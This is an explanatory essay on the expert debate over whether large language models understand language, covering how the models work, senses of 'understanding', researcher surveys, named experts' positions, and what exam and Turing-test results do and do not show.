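# Do Large Language Models Understand Anything? The Disagreement Among Experts

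## What does it mean to ask whether a language model understands?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Google build one by training a neural network, a web of simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections, on very large amounts of writing until it is good at predicting what comes next. They usually train it further to hold conversations and carry out tasks, and offer it to the public as a chatbot such as ChatGPT. These models translate, write software and answer exam questions. Experts disagree about whether they understand any of what they read and write. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a 2022 survey in which researchers split almost exactly in half on the question.

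The disagreement is partly about the machines and partly about what "understand" means. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page for the public, describes ChatGPT as "designed to understand and respond to user questions". A few lines later, it uses "understanding" to mean the relationships between words that the model picks up in training. Hardly anyone doubts that models learn these relationships. The dispute is about whether they have any understanding beyond that. It helps to know first what goes on inside a model.

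### How a language model works

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The splits don't always fall where a reader would make them. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a survey by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, links this inconsistency to the trouble such models had with arithmetic.

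The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adjusts each token's numbers based on the other tokens it can draw on. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the numbers for "it" carry information about "class". After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

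We can try this on a sentence from OpenAI's page: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, with these invented scores.

| Possible next token | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| right | 4 | 66.4% |
| around | 3 | 24.4% |
| back | 2 | 9.0% |
| soup | −2 | 0.2% |

The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, which is why the same question can get different answers. It then adds that token to the text and runs the whole calculation again to pick the next one. A page-long answer takes several hundred repetitions of this process.

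The scores depend on the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that follows. Suppose the next word is "around", to which the model above gave a probability of 24.4 percent. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.41, compared with 0.41 if the next word were "right". The algorithm then shifts all the weights very slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over a body of text that often contains trillions of words.

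Initial training produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". If given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since that is what follows a question on a quiz sheet. Post-training makes it usable. Developers first train it on sample conversations. Human reviewers then rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developers use such rankings to train a second model to score answers. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. For mathematics and computer code, they can also reward answers that pass a program's checks, a method that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

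Many current systems also take in images and sound. Developers wrap models in software that lets them search the web, keep notes or operate a computer, and a system that pursues a goal over many steps this way is called an agent. Developers now also train many models to write out intermediate reasoning at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until it drowns. A model that responded immediately gave the answer "sugar cube" and then produced a line-by-line justification, which included the claim that white sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose coffee. However, the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer. Millière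 and Buckner cite evidence that the logical quality of such steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

The question "does a language model understand?" can be about several different things. In *Machine understanding*, a framework by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a whole class of systems, one particular trained model, that model with tools, and the pair formed by a model and the person prompting it. A model with a calculator will get long multiplication right, but this is little evidence of what the model grasps without one.

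### "It only predicts the next word"

A language model writes everything, including its reasoning steps, one token at a time, so it is true that it predicts the next token. People often conclude from this that prediction is all the model does, and that it cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. They argue that people who make it overlook post-training, in which developers optimise the model for things other than predicting text, and mistake the goal that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

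Their 2024 survey uses a piano to illustrate that a low-level description, however accurate, leaves open what the parts can do once they are organised. Describing a piano as a set of hammers striking strings doesn't imply that it cannot produce harmony. Similarly, describing a brain as a collection of cells firing doesn't tell us what the brain can do.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) make the same complaint in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They argue that someone who says a model only predicts words could just as well say that it only multiplies arrays of numbers. In their view, it counts as a word predictor because its makers adjusted those numbers to predict words. But the makers later adjusted the numbers to answer questions, so by the same reasoning the model is now a question-answerer too. They compare Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy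 once the manufacturer started redesigning it for children. They say WD-40, by contrast, remains a product for displacing water even though many people oil hinges with it, because, as far as they can tell, nobody reformulated it for that use.

I find their other example more telling than the household products. It involves two hypothetical models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice.

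A language model trained on baseball writing and one trained on recipes both predict the next token. The baseball model can list who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but cannot tell you how to whisk an egg. That shared task cannot explain the difference between the models, so any explanation has to mention what each network has learned.

None of this shows that a model understands anything. Play-Doh acquired a new use without understanding it, and Grzankowski and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether models are sensitive to meaning. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom they quote for the opposing view, calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about these models, but he also thinks it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems they have not seen before. A sceptic can also repair the argument with evidence for its missing premise, that nothing built or trained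 in this way could have the ability in question. Mathematicians have proved some limits of that kind for the standard network design. But the sceptic has to defend the premise separately, because the word "only" does not support it.

### Four things "understand" can mean

Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the sceptics' case with the word "tickle". People know what it means for a tickle to make them laugh because they have bodies. A language model could use the word, but it has never had the sensation, and in the sceptics' view, understanding a tickle means connecting the word with a sensation rather than with another word. The argument is appealing partly because it treats several things as one, though they can occur separately.

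One way to understand a word is to be able to use it correctly. A competent speaker can say that a feather tickled her nose, knows that someone who is "tickled pink" is pleased, and would not call a theorem ticklish. The sceptics concede that a language model can do this.

Knowing what a word refers to is a separate matter. "Tickle" refers to a kind of touch and the feeling it causes, and one can ask whether it still refers to these, or to anything, when a model produces it. Reference does not seem to require much knowledge. A man who believes that tickling is a mild skin disease is mistaken, but he is still referring to tickling, because he learned the word from people who use it for tickling. Some philosophers think a model could inherit reference from human writers in the same way, while others hold that words need grounding, a connection to the world that text alone cannot give.

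Understanding can also mean grasping how the parts of a subject fit together, well enough to handle new cases. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher James Woodward, for whom this is the ability to say what would happen if things had been different. People can hardly tickle themselves, and a common explanation is that they can predict the touch. Someone who grasps this can work out that a feather on a mechanical arm they steer themselves should tickle more than their own fingers if the arm follows their hand with a slight delay. A physiologist who has never been ticklish could reach this conclusion, but the man with the skin-disease theory could not, although he refers to tickling as well as anyone.

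Another kind of understanding is knowing what a tickle feels like. A baby who laughs when her father tickles her has this in full, without a word for it or a theory of it. The physiologist lacks it, despite having the words, knowing what they refer to, and having the theory.

A language model could in principle use the word "tickle" flawlessly and have nothing else, or it could also have a working grasp of tickling, good enough for the mechanical arm, and still feel nothing. "Connecting a word with a sensation" is ambiguous, since it could require that the word stand for the sensation or that the speaker have felt it. Tickling is also an example that favours the sceptic. An argument from missing sensations would be much weaker for "bankruptcy" or "prime number", which have no characteristic sensation. "Love" is closer to "tickle". Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner to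 illustrate the idea that understanding sometimes depends on experience. He argues that when a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, the mother is referring to experiences the girl has not had, not to her vocabulary.

Their own framework is slightly different. It treats abilities and internal models as two rival accounts of what understanding is, and the right causal history and the right experiences as further conditions that can be added to either. Functional understanding is defined by what a system can do, regardless of what the system consists of or whether it feels anything. It includes correct use and the grasp that carries over to new cases. Whether understanding also requires consciousness is a separate dispute, so a person can deny that models feel anything without taking a position on whether they can reason through the mechanical arm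 problem.

### Performance and competence

If a model gives the right answer about the arm, it may have worked the answer out, or the answer may have been in its training data if psychologists have written about such a device. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying ability that the test is meant to reveal. Performance is evidence of competence, but a system can perform well without the ability or poorly despite having it.

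A model's success on a test is misleading when the questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. It is also misleading when a surface pattern happens to give the right answer, which they call a shortcut. *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, Melanie Mitchell's column in Quanta Magazine, gives an example: "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster." The model is asked which vehicle was going faster. A model that has learned to associate sports cars with speed will answer correctly without representing anything about one vehicle overtaking another.

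Failure can also be misleading. Someone who knows how to add may get a sum wrong because the numbers are badly printed, and a model that receives "941" as "9" and "41" has a roughly similar handicap. Its wrong answer might be due more to how it received the number than to not knowing how to add.

A deeper question is whether good performance is understanding itself or only evidence of it. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. EQUATION computes half of *g* times the time squared, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and gets 76 percent because it ignores air resistance, which affected the measurements. Two scientists could agree on all the facts about these programs and still disagree about which is better. One who thinks understanding is just good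 performance will prefer LOOK-UP, while one who cares about what is inside will prefer EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance. But if the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP gives no answer for a fall of 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. So even someone who cares only about abilities can prefer EQUATION, if those abilities include handling new cases.

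Language models are not literally look-up tables. Millière and Buckner note that the models memorise some passages word for word, but that they have a limited capacity for memorising and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The models may still do well on tasks that closely resemble their training examples and badly on tasks that resemble them less.

### Mitchell and Krakauer's three questions

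Mitchell and Krakauer, both at the Santa Fe Institute, reduce the debate to three questions. The first is whether talk of language models understanding is a category error, like asking what the number seven weighs. On this view, people mistake associations among tokens for associations between tokens and physical, social or mental experience, and a language model is not the kind of thing that could understand. If that is right, test scores are irrelevant to whether a model understands. This position needs a philosophical defence, which will depend on the sense of "understanding" in question. The claim looks strongest for knowing what a tickle is like, and much weaker for working out the case of the mechanical arm.

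If it is not a category error to ask whether language models understand, the next question is whether they form concepts. Mitchell and Krakauer define a concept as an internal mental model of some category, situation or event, or of oneself, which includes what causes what. They illustrate how compact such mental models are with the move from Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to track the planets, to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's account of gravity. Concepts in this sense let people predict, explain and imagine alternatives from rather little data. In 2022 they judged that AI systems lacked these abilities, apart from "limited sparks" in the largest language models. They were writing about GPT-3 and its contemporaries, before the reasoning systems described above, so that judgement needs checking against newer evidence. The question is still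 useful because researchers can investigate it by looking inside a trained network.

If the answer about concepts is no, their last question is whether statistical correlations, at a scale no human mind could hold, could serve the same purpose as human concepts. A correlation is a shortcut if it fails in some cases, as the association between the fast lane and sports cars does when the mail truck is in that lane. A body of correlations so large that it failed no more often than human concepts would be harder to dismiss, and Mitchell and Krakauer wonder whether it should still be called "spurious" or be considered a new, nonhuman form of understanding. They point out that physicists have long lived with a similar discomfort. Quantum mechanics makes superb predictions, but its critics have always complained that it lets people calculate without understanding.

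## How are the experts divided?

The near-even split that Mitchell and Krakauer describe comes from a poll of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the poll in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, and reported it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 had co-authored at least two recent papers published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. The reported percentages are based on those 327, about 5 percent of the researchers who met that criterion.

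### Could a model ever understand?

Respondents judged the claim that some "generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed, at least weakly. Respondents also guessed how many others would agree, and their guesses averaged 49 percent, so on average they knew how divided the field was.

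Because the statement said "could", a researcher who thought that GPT-3 understood nothing could still agree with it if they expected more of some future model. Disagreeing took more confidence, since it meant at least leaning towards the view that no model trained only on text would ever understand language in any meaningful sense. About half of those who took a side disagreed.

We don't know what the respondents took "understand" to mean. Michael and colleagues deliberately gave no definition and asked people to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Many respondents complained about this, though hardly any called the question ill-posed. So two researchers with the same opinion of the models could have given opposite answers. For example, a researcher who thinks using "tickle" correctly is a kind of understanding would agree, while one who thinks understanding the word requires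 having felt a tickle would not.

Agreement rose to 67 percent when the model could also learn from images or from sensors and motors. So the restriction to text seems to have been the obstacle for at least about one respondent in six. Only 36 percent agreed that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language, although respondents had predicted 47 percent. Some respondents apparently thought that a model could learn to understand from text but that no written test would prove it.

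The 51 percent also depends on who replied. Agreement was 61 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Europe, and 58 percent among men against 37 percent among women. Americans made up 58 percent of the respondents but only 35 percent of ACL members. If they had made up 35 percent of the respondents, and the rates of agreement among Americans and non-Americans had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been about 46 percent, slightly less than half.

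### Are current models intelligent?

A later survey asked whether existing systems are intelligent, rather than whether they understand. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from people working in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and several other fields. Only 29 percent agreed that "current LLM-based systems are intelligent", and 40 percent expected future systems built on similar technology to be intelligent. When respondents picked out the intelligent entries from a list of animals and machines, the share choosing chatbots fell between the shares choosing ants and amoebas.

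They also ticked the criteria that mattered to their own idea of intelligence, and then the ones that they thought current models lacked.

| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
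| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Fewer than a quarter of respondents attached importance to embodiment, which the survey defined as being situated in a physical environment. This suggests that few researchers think intelligence requires a body, though some may still think understanding does.

Only 36 percent of respondents ticked language understanding as lacking, but we cannot assume that the other 64 percent believed that models understand language. An empty box is weak evidence of a positive opinion. Chatbots have no bodies, yet 47 percent of respondents did not tick embodiment as lacking. Højer and colleagues found the figure for language understanding surprising and read it as a change since the even split of 2022, but the two surveys asked different people different questions. The 2022 survey was about what some model could do, and the later one was about what current models lack.

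The researchers recruited volunteers for both surveys through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and both samples consist mostly of academics in North America and Europe. Another 86 people started the second survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped when the questions moved from their background to intelligence. Højer and colleagues suspect that even people interested enough to volunteer find it hard to specify what they mean by "intelligence".

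### Bender and Bubeck at the Computer History Museum

Surveys record experts' answers but not their reasons. Emily Bender and Sébastien Bubeck explained theirs in a public debate on 25 March 2025. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, had co-written the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability without regard to their meaning. Bubeck, of OpenAI, was the lead author of a 2023 paper claiming that the model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises both arguments.

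Bender said that people understand one another through much more than words, including the context and cues from the speaker, whereas a language model trains only on the form of the words. She argued that its answers make sense to us because we are making sense of them. She also thought that the burden of proof lay with those who say models understand, because the claim is extraordinary, and that the data that would help to verify it must not be hidden. In her view, a sensible answer to a typed question may look like reasoning but is evidence only of how closely the system models its training data.

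Bubeck replied that benchmarks do not show understanding, although he described rapid progress on them, from high-school mathematics to problems that no person can solve alone. He said that one can judge understanding only by interacting with a system and probing how deep it can go.

Bender and Bubeck's real disagreement is over whether a long conversation can test understanding. If Bender is right that the human in a conversation supplies the meaning, then a long conversation is the worst test, because the judge keeps contributing to the result. Bubeck could answer that oral examiners have the same problem. They deal with it by asking questions that don't give the answer away and by following up on weak points, and we can do the same with a chatbot. But a chatbot may have read nearly everything written on the subject, while an examiner can usually assume that a student hasn't. So Bender's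 demand for open training data is still justified, even if we reject her view of where the meaning comes from.

Bubeck also suggested that people ask whether a chatbot has helped them understand something, instead of whether it understands. That is a sensible question for a user, but a good textbook can also help people understand. He ended by calling models both parrot and spark, and described understanding as a continuum on which the balance is shifting. This position is more modest than a plain yes, and it is hard to refute because he did not say how far along the continuum a model would have to be to count as understanding.

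### The argument about world models

Some of the other well-known opponents agree in linking understanding to world models, which are internal representations of how some part of the world works. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) includes quotations to this effect from Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, although Gupta and Pruthi themselves doubt that a world model is enough. Ng, a computer scientist, wrote in 2023 that no scientific test for understanding had wide support, but he was comfortable saying that language models understand the world "to some extent" because he thought they build sufficiently complex models of it. The evidence that most impressed him was a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

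Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a similar view in 2023. He said that a network trained to predict text accurately is "learning a world model", which includes people's hopes and motivations. *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review, quotes this alongside Sutskever's more recent remark that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The two statements are compatible, but together they make a weaker claim than the first alone.

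LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a world model. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a world model predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. A system with such a model can plan in a situation it has never faced by working out which actions would lead to the desired state. He says that a pure language model cannot do this, and that developers have to train it for every situation it may meet. It can therefore look "amazingly smart" until someone asks a version of a question that its training did not cover.

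He does not think we can infer much about the physical world from success with text, because text is unusually easy to predict. There are only so many words, so a model can give each a probability, as with "right", "around", "back" and "soup" above. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun says current AI systems "don't come close" to people or animals, at least in understanding the physical world and planning. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports his blunter statement from 2026 that current language models are not intelligent.

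But LeCun's criticism is narrower than these remarks suggest. He accepts that some systems reason by having a language model write many candidate answers and a second network choose the best, but he says these are "no longer pure LLMs". Some of his criticism of pure language models may therefore not apply to them. He also has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain.

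Ng and LeCun disagree mostly about what is inside the models, which researchers can investigate. Keyon Vafa of the Harvard Data Science Initiative tries to do this by judging whether a language model has a stable world model that also works in unfamiliar conditions. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, he says that the world models of current systems are "lacking" and that there is "definitely no consensus" on what understanding means.

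### Hinton and his critics

Hinton makes the strongest claim of anyone discussed here. He said in a 2024 talk that people clearly understand language "in much the same way" as large language models do (Buntz, 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*). He bases this on how the models work. In 1985 he built a tiny network with about 1,000 weights and trained it on 100 examples to predict the next word in a three-word string. The network gave each word random features, then used context to refine them. Hinton thinks today's models do essentially the same on a vastly larger scale, and he calls the idea that they store text and paste it together "nonsense".

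His network shows that a machine can learn useful features of words by predicting them. It doesn't show that people learn language this way, which the comparison with people assumes.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, rejects the comparison. He wrote *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does* in response to a 2026 interview with Big Technology in which Hinton called current models conscious, but part of his reply is about understanding. He argues that similar outputs do not imply similar processes, and that a language model "effectively memorizes the entire internet" while a person builds a mental model through experience. He also endorses Pope Leo XIV's remark that "true comprehension comes from experience, not text approximation".

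Marcus is right that similar outputs can come from different processes, but this doesn't answer Hinton's 2024 argument, which was about the process. The reply that a model "memorizes the entire internet" is also weak because, as Millière and Buckner point out, models have a limited capacity for memorising. The appeal to experience is a more serious objection, because if comprehension requires experience of the world, it doesn't matter how well a network's features for words match ours.

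Hinton has also replied to people who cite the models' fabrications, often called hallucinations, as proof that the models understand nothing. At a conference in Tenerife in October 2026, he said that people also reconstruct memories and confabulate about things they think they know, according to ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026). This reply works against anyone who thinks a single confident falsehood settles the matter, but it is less effective against Mitchell, who objects to the kind of mistakes models make. Her essay describes systems that do advanced mathematics but fail at elementary problems, or struggle when someone rewords a question in a way that no person would find harder. A person's skill at one task is usually a better guide to their skill at similar tasks than a model's is.

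### Doubts about the words

Mitchell writes that appearing to understand language does not mean that models "actually understand it as humans do", which leaves open whether they understand it in some other way. She discussed the subject again in August 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) similarly summarised her view as being that AI doesn't "think" or "reason" like humans.

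Mitchell is also suspicious of the question. In the essay, she suggests that people treat a chatbot as an individual mind partly because of the name "artificial intelligence". Two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had preferred "complex information processing". Some scholars now compare language models with libraries, printing presses and markets, which give people access to what others have worked out, and which nobody tests for intelligence. Mitchell's most practical example is from copyright law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person learning from textbooks. She points out that this defence would fail if a model were more like a library than a reader.

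Experts on both sides object to the term "artificial intelligence", so the objection is not a reliable sign of what someone believes about the models. Bender won't use the term and talks about "automation" instead. Bubeck also dislikes it, because he thinks that models are intelligent in a different way from people.

In September 2026, the science magazine Undark published interviews with five experts about whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, comments on the interviews in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?* (Downes, 2026). He reports that most of the experts took human and machine intelligence to be fundamentally different. Bender, one of the five, said that people attach meaning to words. Downes complains that the experts describe differences without saying what produces them. He suspects that they don't know, since nobody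 has explained how people attach meaning to words. His own view is that the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same. But our ignorance about people doesn't support his view any more than the opposite one, and it is a reason to be less confident in both.

### Does the division follow discipline?

The table gives each person's field and the most recent statement cited here.

| Person | Field | View of current models | Main reason | Latest statement |
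|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks | They understand language much as people do | They learn features of words from context | October 2026, ABC Color |
| Ilya Sutskever | Neural networks | They have acquired an understanding of the world but generalise much worse than people | Predicting text well requires understanding the world | Autumn 2025, The Yale Review |
| Andrew Ng | Computer science | They understand the world "to some extent" | They build models of it | 2023, Gupta and Pruthi |
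| Sébastien Bubeck | Machine learning | They understand to a degree | How deep they can go when someone probes them | March 2025, Computer History Museum |
| Emily Bender | Computational linguistics | They do not understand | They learn only the form of words | September 2026, Downes |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive science | They mimic people | They have no mental model built through experience | 2026, Marcus |
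| Yann LeCun | Neural networks | They understand the physical world poorly | They lack a world model to plan with | 2026, The Decoder |
| Melanie Mitchell | Computer science | They do not understand as humans do | Their mistakes are unlike human ones | August 2026, Quanta Magazine |

Hinton and LeCun won the same prize for work on the same technology but reached opposite conclusions, so technical knowledge alone cannot explain the division. The 2022 survey also supports this, since it found an even split within a single field.

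Linguists look like the best case for a division by discipline, but even they disagree with one another. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, about 86 percent of computational linguists did not consider current models intelligent, more than in any other group. Hinton has complained that some linguists, including Noam Chomsky, were too slow to revise their views as the evidence came in. But Leon Bergen, a linguist, co-wrote a 2026 comment in *Nature* that argues for human-level intelligence in machines. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, lists his co-authors as a philosopher and two data scientists. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist who appeared with Hinton in Tenerife, agreed that people had underestimated the models.

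About 73 percent of survey respondents who gave their field as "AI" did not consider the models intelligent, while about 45 percent of cognitive scientists considered them intelligent. Respondents from different fields chose nearly the same criteria for intelligence. Researchers seem to agree roughly on what intelligence involves but disagree about whether the models have it, although two people who both chose "reasoning" may mean different things by it.

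Experts' disciplines may have more influence on what they require before they say that something understands. The *Harvard Gazette* also interviewed the philosopher Cheryl Chen, who said that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. The computer scientist Stratos Idreos was content for a specialised model to find cures for rare diseases without knowing what a disease is. He said this was useful whether or not it counted as understanding.

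Answers to the survey also varied with career stage and research goals. About 77 percent of senior researchers did not consider current models intelligent, whereas 48 percent of postdoctoral researchers and 56 percent of students did. The 16 percent who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to think it already existed. Working towards that goal may make people readier to see signs of success, or people who already consider the models intelligent may be more likely to choose it.

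## Does passing exams written for people show understanding?

Many American universities use the SAT in admissions. Its reading and writing section is scored from 200 to 800, and when a student gets 700, hardly anyone wonders whether she understood the passages. We credit her with understanding because of what she can do, without looking inside her head, and we accept tests like the SAT as a way of measuring it. If a language model gets the same score on the same questions, anyone who credits the student but not the model needs a reason for treating them differently.

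The argument is that an exam score should count as much for a model as for a student unless someone can explain why it shouldn't. The score isn't proof of understanding even for a student, who could have guessed or cheated. Critics have offered several reasons to give a model's score less weight, and some of them are good.

### From Turing's game to functional understanding

The argument goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because answering it by studying how people use the words would call for something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and we see whether the interrogator is wrong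 as often as before. In the version that people now call the Turing test, one player is a human and the other a machine, and the interrogator has to pick the human.

Later in the paper, Turing compares the game to an oral exam, which examiners already use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing's reply is the original version of the complaint about a double standard. He says that by Jefferson's standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person.

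Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, say a model functionally understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. By this definition, chess programs understand chess and a pocket calculator understands long division. They also imagine a chatbot, Z, that only does mathematical operations and seems to have no experiences, yet excels on every language test anyone has devised or ever will. They don't say whether Z understands, but they think people who say it does are using the functional definition, while people who say it doesn't believe that understanding requires consciousness.

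Someone might object that whether Z understands depends on how it gets its answers, because a giant table of stored replies would understand nothing. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z cannot be such a table. Language allows endlessly many meaningful texts and any machine has a finite memory, so the table would lack some question, whereas Z by definition never fails where people succeed. Even a table limited to short questions would be too large to build. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10<sup>400</sup> strings of 100 words. If only one in 10<sup>200</sup> made sense, the table would still need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Goldstein and Stanovsky similarly argue that Z cannot rely on surface tricks, since a misleading pattern must give the wrong answer somewhere.

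I think this reply works for Z, but only because Z passes every possible test. A real model has passed particular tests with a limited number of questions, and memory or a trick might be enough to pass them.

### The comment in *Nature*

The best-known recent version of the argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* comment co-written by Leon Bergen and the philosopher David Danks. It uses a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and concludes that current models have it.

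Johnson describes how they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier is gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly anyone has made. They claim that the leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

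Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. We compare the hypotheses that could account for an observation and accept the one that explains it best. We judge other people's understanding without looking inside their heads. As the comment quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* puts it, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". Chen, Belkin and colleagues say the same applies to machines.

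The comment is about general intelligence, but it also has consequences for understanding. Its definition of general intelligence requires depth, and it is hard to see how a system could reliably solve doctoral-level physics problems without a functional understanding of some physics. For a system to have a world model, Chen, Belkin and colleagues require only that it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different, which is nearly the same as Woodward's account of grasping a subject. If they are right, models have functional understanding in many fields. Their argument doesn't show that a model knows what a tickle feels like, nor does it depend on that.

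### What the models have scored

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave the model's SAT scores as 710 for reading and writing and 700 for mathematics, at about the 93rd and 89th percentiles of human test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 670 and 590. These results were startling at the time but are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have moved on to much harder exams.

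Models have also passed Turing's test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study with nearly 500 participants. An interrogator chatted with a person and a model at the same time, and after five minutes, or fifteen in a replication, had to say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. They picked LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, 56 percent of the time. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 was picked 36 percent of the time and LLaMa 38 percent.

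If the interrogators had been unable to tell the difference, they would have picked GPT-4.5 as the human about half the time. They picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the study (and is not the Bergen of the *Nature* comment), says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled interrogators 23 percent of the time, slightly more than the 21 percent for GPT-4o, but nobody would conclude that ELIZA understands more. The interrogators were trying to identify a person, not testing knowledge of a subject as an oral examiner would, so I don't think the result is strong evidence for or against understanding.

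One of the hardest exams is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. It had 50 problems when it appeared in July 2025, and the best model scored about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch later found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). QbitAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

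Epoch changed the problems between the two results, and the 2025 models may have lost marks for correct answers to faulty questions, so we can't treat the change from 5 to 97.6 percent as a rise on a single exam. But Astra's score on the corrected set doesn't depend on that comparison, and few mathematicians could match it outside their own specialities.

### Why a score means something for a student

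A test is valid when there is good evidence for the conclusions people draw from its scores. The SAT has fewer than a hundred questions, but universities use its scores to judge how a student will cope with thousands of other texts and problems. The College Board, which runs the test, supports this use with studies showing that students with higher scores tend to get better grades in their first year at university.

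Such studies depend on facts about people. People who can work out what one unfamiliar passage implies can usually do the same with another, and they cannot have memorised much of the internet. Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor behind this *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that researchers have argued about general intelligence in machines largely without reference to this work.

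The College Board's studies did not include language models. A chart that estimates a child's age from her height may be very accurate, but we can't use it to estimate the age of a tree. The SAT might work better for models than the chart does for trees, but researchers would have to test that.

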